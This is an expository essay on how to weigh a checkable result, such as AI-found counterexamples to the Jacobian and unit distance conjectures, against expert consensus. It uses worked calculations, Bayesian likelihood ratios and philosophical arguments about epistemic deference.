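# When an AI should trust its own verified result over expert consensus

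## The question, and a result anyone can check

An AI system sometimes produces a result that specialists did not expect but that other people can test, such as a proof, a working program or a counterexample. Whoever judges the result, whether the system itself or a person responsible for its output, can then consider both the outcome of the test and the opinion of experts. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the judge has to decide how much weight to give each. AI systems have now settled enough open problems in mathematics to make this a practical question.

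One such conflict is small enough to work through in full. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard University and the AI company Anthropic, announced on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reprints the post, in which Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem and Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or disproved. This one had been open since 1939, and the mathematician Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. Alpöge's post contained a counterexample, a single case in which a general statement fails.

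### Polynomial maps and the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial is an expression that combines variables and numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying, such as x² − 3xy + 5. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using one polynomial for each output. For instance, the map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) sends (2, 1) to (2, 5). Its inverse, the polynomial map (x, y) → (x, y − x²), sends (2, 5) back to (2, 1). Some polynomial maps have no inverse. The map (x, y) → (x, y²) sends both (2, 3) and (2, −3) to (2, 9), so nobody can tell from (2, 9) alone which point it came from.

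The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map enlarges or shrinks small regions near a given point, with a minus sign if the map flips them over. In two dimensions it depends on four slopes, each the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the other input stays fixed. If the slopes are a and b for the first output and c and d for the second, the determinant is ad − bc. For (x, y + x²) the slopes are 1, 0, 2x and 1, so the determinant is 1 at every point. For (x, y²) they are 1, 0, 0 and 2y, so the determinant is 2y. It is zero along the line y = 0, where the map folds the plane onto itself.

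A map with a polynomial inverse must have a determinant that is a non-zero constant. Applying the map and then its inverse returns every region to its original size, so the determinant is never zero, and a polynomial that is never zero over the complex numbers is constant. Arno van den Essen (2026) recounts in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether the reverse also holds. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians usually state over the complex numbers, claims that every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

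*Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, a 1997 survey by van den Essen, puts the question in a form that is easier to test. If a polynomial map sends two different points to the same place, must its determinant be zero somewhere? The two versions are equivalent because, by a 1962 theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht, a polynomial map that never sends two different points to the same place has a polynomial inverse. A single polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would therefore refute the conjecture.

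### The calculation

Alpöge's map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4) the product xy is 0, so 1 + xy = 1 and 4 + 3xy = 4. Substituting gives:

- First output: 1³ × (−1/4) + 0² × 1 × 4 = −1/4
- Second output: 0 + 3 × 0 × 1² × (−1/4) + 3 × 0 × 0² × 4 = 0
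- Third output: 2 × 0 − 3 × 0² × 0 − 0³ × (−1/4) = 0

At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2, 4 + 3xy = −1/2 and y² = 9/4. Then:

- First output: (−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second output: −3/2 + 3 × 1 × (−1/2)² × 13/2 + 3 × 1 × 9/4 × (−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third output: 2 × 1 − 3 × 1² × (−3/2) − 1³ × 13/2 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0). It also sends a third point there, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), because reversing the signs of x and y together doesn't change the first output and only flips the signs of the other two, which are zero. The map therefore has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

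The determinant takes more work to check. Three inputs and three outputs give nine slopes, which form a square with three rows. At (0, 0, −1/4) the rows are (0, 0, 1), (−3/4, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. It is also −2 at (1, −3/2, 13/2). Checking individual points can't show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but a computer algebra system can, because it treats x, y and z as symbols and keeps fractions exact. It works out the nine slopes as polynomials, multiplies out the determinant and collects like terms. Every term that contains a variable cancels, leaving −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for this calculation.

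Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this "an extremely quick verification" and then counted coefficients to show how unlikely the cancellation looks. For a map of degree seven, the determinant could contain terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one have to vanish (the post gives 1,299, a slip in evaluating the correct formula). A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The rest of the problem depends on the map being hard to find but easy to check.

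Anyone who distrusts computer algebra can use a stricter check, a proof assistant. This is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a person or a program writes a proof so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step is valid, so a reader relying on the verdict has to trust the kernel but can ignore most of the software around it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Eva Roytburg (2026), for *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that the result had already passed a check in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) proved it again in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

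The explanation came after the check. Mathew told Roytburg that one can see the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao supplied one within two days. It starts with a cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways: t − 1 with t² − 5t + 6, t − 2 with t² − 4t + 3, and t − 3 with t² − 3t + 2. Multiplication sends all three pairs to the same cubic. Yet someone who already knows roughly which pair they started from can recover it exactly from the cubic, provided the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near each such pair, but not overall. Tao then imposed two conditions that cut the collection of such pairs down to three dimensions, and found a polynomial change of coordinates that turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates,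 multiplication is Alpöge's map, up to minor changes of variable. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the change of coordinates exists, but the proof does not depend on having one.

The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

### What a model has learned, and what it can calculate

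If a language model's training text ends before July 19, 2026, that text describes the Jacobian conjecture as open and claimed solutions as failures, with good reason. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* reports at least five published proofs that turned out to be wrong, along with many unpublished attempts. Ludwig Kraus, who first stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, presented it as the result of a proof that was flawed. In Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the mathematician Melissa Lee recalls that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both eminent in the twentieth century, claimed proofs that contained subtle errors. In November 2004 an email by the algebraist Mel Hochster circulated under the heading "The Jacobian Conjecture in the Plane Is Solved," but the plane case is still open.

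A model trained on this history will tend to repeat it. A couple of days after Alpöge's post, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude called the premise false and said no counterexample existed. Claude also asked for a source and added that such a result would be a major one. This was a fair reply, because the question did not include the formula and Claude had nothing to calculate.

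Once the formula is in front of it, the position changes. The same model can substitute fractions and expand a determinant, or write the few lines of code that do so, and can therefore settle the claim without a source. It now has a memory that the problem is open and a calculation that closes it. (Models that people showed the formula that July differed in what they did next, and some rejected it.)

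People usually describe the memory's contribution as a prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence. A very low prior was sensible for the bare sentence "I have disproved the Jacobian conjecture." But the failures behind that prior were largely attempted proofs. A proof has to cover every polynomial map and takes many steps, any of which may contain a mistake. Alpöge's claim concerns one map, and all of its supporting evidence fits on a page, so the old failure rate is a poor guide to the chance of an error once someone has checked that page.

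### Four things that "consensus" can mean

People who say that a result goes against expert consensus may be describing quite different situations.

Expert consensus can mean that experts believe a statement is true, or false, without a proof either way. For example, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* notes that most people in the field believe P ≠ NP, meaning that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Such belief rests on special cases, analogies and failed searches, and it deserves some weight. Belief in the Jacobian conjecture was weaker than one might expect. Harvard's course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book saying that experts widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions but suspected it was false in higher ones. Monash Lens cites a 2017 comment from a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, "some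 smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that refutes it. A model that rejected Alpöge's map out of deference to experts would have relied on an opinion that many of them did not hold.

Experts may instead believe that a problem is out of reach. This is a judgment about the available methods and the people using them, so it has no bearing on what the answer is, and it can be wrong about the methods too. After the announcement, van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, tried to work out how a person might have found such a map without AI. He took x + x²y + x³z as one component, made the other two as simple as possible, and solved for the coefficients with elementary algebra. The result is Alpöge's map after a change of scale. He had the benefit of hindsight, since he knew that a counterexample existed and a former student had pointed out a telling feature of its third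 component, but everything in the derivation was available forty years ago.

A matter may also be settled, by proof or by measurement. Stuart Wang proved in 1980 that the conjecture holds, in any number of dimensions, for maps of degree at most two. If an AI system presented a counterexample of degree two, either its calculation or Wang's proof would have to contain an error. The proof takes about a dozen lines in van den Essen's 1997 survey and anyone can check it, so suspicion should fall on the calculation. No such theorem rules out Alpöge's map, whose components have degrees 7, 6 and 4 (Gao 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). Some results are also more settled than others. According to MathWorld, one recent computer-assisted argument would rule out two-dimensional counterexamples below degree 125, but its author has asked for outside review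 before anyone treats it as established. In the experimental sciences, repeated measurement settles questions as proof does in mathematics, which is why a claimed perpetual-motion machine meets more resistance than a surprising polynomial.

Finally, few people may have looked for an answer. Gao constructs several new maps in higher dimensions and leaves open a complete description of how many points each one sends to the same place. That problem is formally as open as the Jacobian conjecture was, but it dates from 2026 and has no record of failed attempts. Parts of a famous problem can be just as unexplored. In the 1990s, David Wright and Engelbert Hubbers confirmed the conjecture for a special family of cubic maps in three and four dimensions, Hubbers using a powerful computer. Because they examined only cubic maps, neither could have found a map of degree seven. People had probably looked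 less hard where the answer was than the 87 years since Keller's question suggest.

### Three tasks

How much any of this should count depends on what the judge is trying to do. Someone deciding whether to attempt a problem has no result yet, so the experts' view of its difficulty is among the best evidence available. They also have to consider how long an attempt would take. A mathematician may need years, whereas Fable's attempt, by Alpöge's account, ran during a football match. When an attempt takes that little time, even a small chance of success can make it worthwhile, and a model that declines to try because a problem is famous is judging the effort by how long it would take a human.

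An AI judging a result it has just found has to determine whether the calculation is right and whether it answers the question people were asking. It no longer has to ask whether the problem was within reach, since a correct map would show that it was. The danger is that the AI is checking its own work and may repeat a mistake from its first derivation in the second.

Someone who receives a result from another person may know nothing about how it was found. Van den Essen received the map by email from a former student on July 20 and could tell only that AI was involved in how Alpöge had found it. The sender might have miscopied a sign or been joking. Such doubts can justify leaving a long argument unread, because a recipient has limited time and most such arguments are wrong. But a checkable result comes with something others can test without trusting its author, so the recipient can do the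 calculation despite any doubts about the sender.

### Two errors

The judge can go wrong by dismissing a true result or by accepting a false one. Dismissing a true result tends to attract less notice, because it leads to no retraction. In this case it would have meant more years spent trying to prove a false statement, and MathWorld lists the image conjecture, the vanishing conjecture and most cases of the Dixmier conjecture among those that are also false as a result. Accepting false results led to the published "proofs" of the last century, and other people may build on such a result before anyone finds the flaw. AI systems add a particular risk because language models, as Buzzard warned in Roytburg's article, tend to bridge the gaps in a long argument with plausible filler.

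Always siding with the experts means accepting fewer false results but also rejecting true ones that contradict the consensus. Always siding with one's own calculation has the opposite effect. For Alpöge's map, a judge can avoid both errors in a few minutes because the check is short and complete. Most results are longer, and their checks are incomplete.

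## How to weigh expert belief against a check

When a result contradicts what specialists believe, passing a check is evidence for the result, and the specialists' disbelief is evidence against it. How much their disbelief should weigh depends on how likely they would have been to hold it even if the result were correct. The number of specialists doesn't settle this, because a thousand people may disbelieve the result for the same reason.

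### When many opinions count as one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) examined how a layperson can choose between specialists who contradict each other. One strategy is to side with most other specialists. Goldman objected that these others may have no information of their own. The followers of a guru believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them give no more reason to believe it than the guru does alone. A rumor likewise gains no credibility when a second and third person repeat it.

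The argument rests on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A second expert of the same quality who judges independently multiplies the ratio by another 4, making 16, and ten such experts give a ratio of more than a million. But if the second expert copies the first, they are certain to agree whether the claim is true or false. Their agreement multiplies the ratio by 1, so it stays at 4 however many others copy the first expert. Someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time, regardless of the truth, also contributes a factor of 1, since 40/40 is 1.

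A second expert's opinion adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or may have heard the first expert's reasons and looked for objections before accepting them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. It could fail, for example, where people choose carefully whom to follow, since a large following would then be some evidence that the leader is reliable. Even so, the followers would be vouching for the leader without having examined the claim.

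Failure to find a counterexample supports a conjecture only to the extent that the searches would have found one if it existed. Suppose past searches had a 90% chance of finding a counterexample if there was one. They were certain to find nothing if the conjecture is true and had a 10% chance of finding nothing if it is false, so their failure has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the conjecture's favor. If they had only a 1% chance of finding a counterexample, the ratio is about 1.01, and even decades of failed searches provide almost no evidence for the conjecture.

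### What mathematicians believed about unit distances

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve.

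Erdős did better for large n by using a finer grid. The number 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so on a grid of whole-number points, each point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős made the number of unit-distance pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The OpenAI model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

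Most specialists had believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a shorter version of the disproof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper. Noga Alon calls the conjecture the common belief and thinks that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Some evidence for the conjecture came from theorems, cited in OpenAI's announcement, showing that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Timothy Gowers expected it to be proved eventually because it implies a related conjecture about the number of different distances among n points, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. But their result was weak support, because a false statement can have true consequences.

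Few of these people had tried to show that Erdős was wrong. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it." Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort probably went into proving the conjecture, partly because Erdős so often said he believed it. Yet Erdős offered money for either a proof or a disproof, $300 in 1982 and later $500, so he seems to have been more open to a disproof than many of the people who adopted his opinion.

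Other work tried to lower the known upper limit on the number of pairs, a constant times n^(4/3), which three mathematicians proved in 1984. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes one such attempt, made mostly from 2015 to 2021, that got stuck. Such work could not have produced a counterexample even if it had succeeded.

At least one mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, did look for a counterexample. He worked briefly on replacing Erdős's grid with points from more elaborate number systems, but considered only families of systems whose dimension stays below a fixed limit. He had thought of letting the dimension grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The model's construction lets the dimension grow and then projects the points onto the plane. Sawin explains that specialists had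 little reason to try this because the natural calculation in any single system of this type gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing systems would help. The improvement appears only along an infinite sequence of systems of increasing dimension.

Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed in order to find the counterexample:

- enough interest to spend significant time on the problem
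- a serious intention to disprove the conjecture
- a belief that other number systems were worth exploring at length
- enough knowledge of class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing theorems would complete the argument

If one able mathematician in ten met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. These figures are invented, but they show how a famous problem can attract many people and still receive very little of the work that would have solved it.

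### What the experts said afterward

None of the nine mathematicians treated the old belief as a reason to doubt the proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check it, wrote that he soon became convinced. Alon found the answer surprising and called the solution an outstanding achievement. Gowers and Tsimerman would both have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Victor Wang remarked that the argument was relatively smooth to check because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time if it had been longer.

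The experts also reconsidered what the earlier lack of a counterexample had meant. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group would have found one if they had searched for as long as these experts spent studying the model's proof. She can't test this, since the experts now know the answer, but it fits what the others say about where the effort went. She adds that without the proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people should perhaps play devil's advocate more often.

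Gowers reports that when he first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. The type of result therefore matters, as well as the fame of the problem, when estimating the chance that an AI system has succeeded.

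### What a reputation for difficulty can tell a judge

Two months later, another OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a fifty-year-old statement about networks, with a short argument that combined known methods. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The problem can then stay open because few people work on it, and each further decade seems to confirm that it is hard.

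A new result can also encourage experts to return to related problems. After the unit distance result, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. In Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom says he had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and that people are "willing to try a bit harder" once they know something might be possible.

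A problem's reputation for difficulty is still some evidence about whether an attempt will succeed. Successes get more news coverage than failures, so a few striking solutions may make the success rate seem higher than it is. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its best system had solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried. Someone who knew only that such a system had attempted one of these problems should have expected it to fail.

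The expectation that a claimed proof of a hard problem is wrong belongs in the prior, the probability assigned to the proof being correct before anyone checks it. Once someone has checked the proof, the problem's difficulty gives no further reason to doubt it. An expert who responds that the problem is too hard for the proof to be right counts the difficulty twice and hasn't identified a faulty step.

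### Combining the prior with the check

Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the check into account. When a claim passes a check, the likelihood ratio is the proportion of true claims that pass divided by the proportion of false claims that pass (the check's false-pass rate).

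In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 100,000 claims as surprising as a solution to a famous problem, and 1 in 1,000 is correct. That makes 100 true claims and 99,900 false ones. Every check in the example passes 95% of true claims, so each lets 95 true claims through.

The system first reviews its own work, and this review passes one in five false claims. That lets through 19,980 false claims along with the 95 true ones, so a claim that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being true. The review multiplies the odds by almost five, but they started so low that the claim is still very unlikely to be true.

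If a formal proof in a proof assistant replaces the review and 2% of false claims still get through, about 1,998 false claims pass, and the chance that a passing claim is true rises to about 4.5%. These false claims all pass because of statement mismatch, in which the formal proof is valid but proves something other than the intended claim. The chance is still low, even though the computer has checked the logic correctly, because there are so many false claims that the few with mismatches outnumber the true claims that pass by about 21 to 1.

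Finally, two people compare the formal statement with the intended one. Each misses a mismatch one time in ten, and neither rejects a correct statement. If their errors are independent, both miss the same mismatch one time in a hundred, so about 20 false claims pass, and a claim that passes has about an 83% chance of being true. If they always miss the same mismatches, about 200 false claims pass and the chance is about 32%, the same as with one reader.

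| Check | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 1 in 5 | 4.75 | 0.5% |
| Formal proof | 1 in 50 | 47.5 | 4.5% |
| Formal proof, two readers with identical errors | 1 in 500 | 475 | 32% |
| Formal proof, two readers with independent errors | 1 in 5,000 | 4,750 | 83% |

The least reliable link limits the whole check. With a 2% rate of undetected mismatch, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50, even if every true claim passes and the kernel never makes a mistake. A year spent improving the kernel would leave the 4.5% unchanged, whereas two careful readers raise it to 83% in an afternoon. Another link may then become the limit. Suppose the software setup has a fault that the readers cannot see and that lets through a further 1 in 1,000 false claims. About 120 false claims now pass in total, so the 83% falls to about 44%, and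 adding more readers would barely help.

Repeating a self-review also helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. Five reviews with fully independent errors would together pass about 77% of true claims but only 0.03% of false ones, raising the chance that a passing claim is true from 0.5% to about 71%. If the system makes the same mistake every time, five reviews provide no more evidence than one.

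The unit distance proof shows how independent checks can share assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof and an independent version of about 33,000 lines from a system called Aleph Prover. Both assume the same two earlier theorems. Their agreement is good evidence that the new part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't protect against an error in either theorem. The team behind the shorter version addressed that risk separately by comparing its statements of the two theorems with the published sources. Number theorists use both theorems widely, so the remaining risk is small, but a third formal proof with the same assumptions wouldn't reduce it.

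The prior matters most when the check is weak. If the experts' reasons justified a prior of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the formal proof alone would raise the chance that the result is true to 84%. A judge who takes a low prior from a consensus based on little searching may therefore reject a result that deserved acceptance. The prior for a claimed disproof also can't exceed the chance that the conjecture is false, and it has to allow for the many disproofs that are mistaken. Wood warns that the unit distance success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

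None of this makes much practical difference for a short, complete calculation such as the one for Alpöge's map. If the false-pass rate is one in a million, a claim that passes is about 99.9% likely to be true, even with a prior of 1 in 1,000.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

A proof or calculation often comes with a conclusion far more certain than the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

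P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given." An expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound.

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million. Most of the overall risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, and the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

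The same formula shows where expert belief still matters after a check. Suppose the checks leave a 99% chance that a disproof is sound, and experts would otherwise give the conjecture a 10% chance of being false. The chance that it is false is then 1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 99.1%. The experts' opinion counts only in the 1% of cases where the disproof fails. If they had been certain that the conjecture was true, the total would have dropped only to 99%. (The 99% already takes the prior into account, so the experts' doubts shouldn't reduce it again.)

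Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to claims of impossibility. A demonstration that something can't happen gives it zero probability only if the demonstration is sound. Even an established theorem, such as Stuart Wang's on maps of degree at most two, could have a flawed proof, though a new calculation that contradicts the theorem is far more likely to be wrong. A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the remaining doubt more if it is likely to hold even when the first fails.

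### Argument and authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, says that argument "screens off" authority. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%, but someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%. Learning that it is also night should not change the second estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

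When things go well, the truth of a claim leads to good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade the experts. Someone who can't assess the arguments has reason to rely on the experts, since their belief suggests that good arguments exist, but someone who has the full argument and can follow it learns little more from the experts' belief. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument).

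Yudkowsky acknowledges that the screening is never quite complete in practice. An expert may know of contrary evidence that the argument omits, or may judge a doubtful step using decades of experience. A mathematical proof comes closest to complete screening because it has to contain everything its conclusion depends on. Any problem an expert knows of must be in a particular step or in the statement, and the expert can point to it.

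Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can assess from statements that anyone can. The same statement can move from one group to the other. Laypeople today can't judge a prediction that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. A counterexample can also move a conjecture into the group that anyone can assess, as Alpöge's map did for the Jacobian conjecture. The unit distance proof opened its question to fewer people, because following it still takes training in number theory.

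### The case for deference

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should almost always adopt the view of an idealized consensus of experts, however persuasive they find their own reasons. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges, have discussed all the evidence, and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam gives it a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 0.6, and over many such disagreements would make smaller errors than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam has no reason to do otherwise merely because one of the two opinions is his. If his own reasons lead him to move from 0.6 back toward 0.8, he counts them twice, since they already produced his 0.8.

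Lewis thinks Adam should defer almost completely to others when they know more than he does, just as someone who has read an atomic clock learns nothing more from a sundial. Lewis also expects most people who believe they have new evidence against a consensus to be mistaken. The experts may already know about the evidence and consider it weak, or it may be irrelevant.

Yudkowsky takes the opposing side in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that how far to trust a consensus depends on what would happen if it were wrong. In the market for large company shares, thousands of skilled people compete to find errors, and anyone who finds one can profit by correcting it, so an amateur who thinks a share price is obviously wrong should doubt his own reasoning. The governors of Japan's central bank, by contrast, received no bonus when the economy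 grew, and nobody outside could overrule them. Yudkowsky therefore felt able to side with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money. He reports that the economy began to grow after the bank changed course, but one favorable outcome is weak evidence that he can tell good critics from bad ones.

By this standard, the consensus on unit distances falls in between. Any mathematician could have published a counterexample and would have become well known for it, so nobody was blocking a correction. But mathematicians risked spending months on the search without finding anything, which discouraged them from trying when it looked hopeless. A false conjecture can also go uncorrected for eighty years, whereas a market trader can learn within days whether a guess was right.

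Another chapter of the book, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns that a careless reasoner who judges experts in this way will find a broken institution wherever it is convenient. *Book review* (2017), a blogger's assessment of the book, adds that people who claim to detect such failures need decent evidence that they are better judges than average. In an online discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis argues more specifically that to bet against experts with confidence, a person must be able to identify reliably the cases in which the experts are wrong. Otherwise, it may still be worth investigating the contrary idea as if it were right, while continuing to defer to the experts about what is true. An AI system that suspects a conjecture is false can follow this advice by spending an hour looking for a counterexample without announcing that the experts are mistaken.

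A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of the essay, asks what Lewis's rule of strong deference requires if experts on knowledge reject it. Anyone following the rule would then have to abandon it. This is a problem for deference as a universal principle, but it doesn't refute the practical observation that experts usually know more than their critics.

The two sides differ less than they seem to when a result is checkable. Lewis says that someone with new evidence should predict what experts would think after seeing it, allow for overconfidence, and adopt that view. The natural test is to publish the evidence and see whether experts change their minds. OpenAI did essentially this when it sent the unit distance proof to outside mathematicians, who abandoned the old belief once they had checked the proof. If a proof is correct and short enough to read, Lewis's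 method will therefore favor it over the existing consensus, which experts formed without having seen the proof.

A disproof also removes the symmetry between Adam and Beatrice, who have the same evidence and could otherwise settle their disagreement only by comparing judgments. They can examine the disproof together, and Beatrice can ask which step fails. A commenter on *Against Modesty's Bailey* notes that credentials matter when someone says only "trust me I'm an expert," but not when the reply is "here's an explicit disproof, who cares where it came from." Most results fall between those extremes, and a two-hundred-page proof that nobody has read is, for now, closer to a bare assertion.

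### Empirical claims

No check on a claim about the physical or social world is as complete as a proof. Ord and colleagues divide the ways in which a scientific argument can fail into three parts. The background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If a calculation's correctness doesn't depend on the other two, the probability that the argument is sound is:

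P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Suppose an argument's theory, model and calculation have a 99%, 90% and 99% chance of being right. The argument then has about an 88% chance of being sound. If an AI system verifies the calculation perfectly, the chance that the calculation is right rises to 100%, but the chance that the argument is sound rises only to about 89%. Most of the doubt is about the model, which recalculation can't test.

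Calculations go wrong often enough to be worth checking. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. They also mention a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Even a correct formula would have produced the wrong trajectory with mismatched units.

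Bayes' rule works as before, but the likelihood ratios tend to be smaller. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 16. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, one positive result raises the chance that the effect is real to only 1.6%, and three independent ones raise it to about 80%. But if there is a 1% chance that a fault in a shared instrument produces the same false effect every time, the combined ratio can't exceed 100 and the chance that the effect is real can't exceed about 9%, however many times the experiment is repeated. A positive result from a different instrument would then be much stronger evidence than another from the same one, because more runs on the same instrument reduce random error but don't remove the fault.

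Expert opinion also deserves more weight here than it does against a proof. A specialist may know that a sensor drifts in warm weather, or that patients in some types of trial tend to drop out when treatment fails. An AI system working from the published data may have no way to discover this. Its argument can be valid and still omit the fact that explains the result, so the specialist's opinion is still evidence even after the system has checked its argument.

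The specialists may also share a bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The two sets of reports may have covered different drugs, which could explain part of the gap, but a judge who counted the company-funded reports as independent confirmations would probably overrate the drugs.

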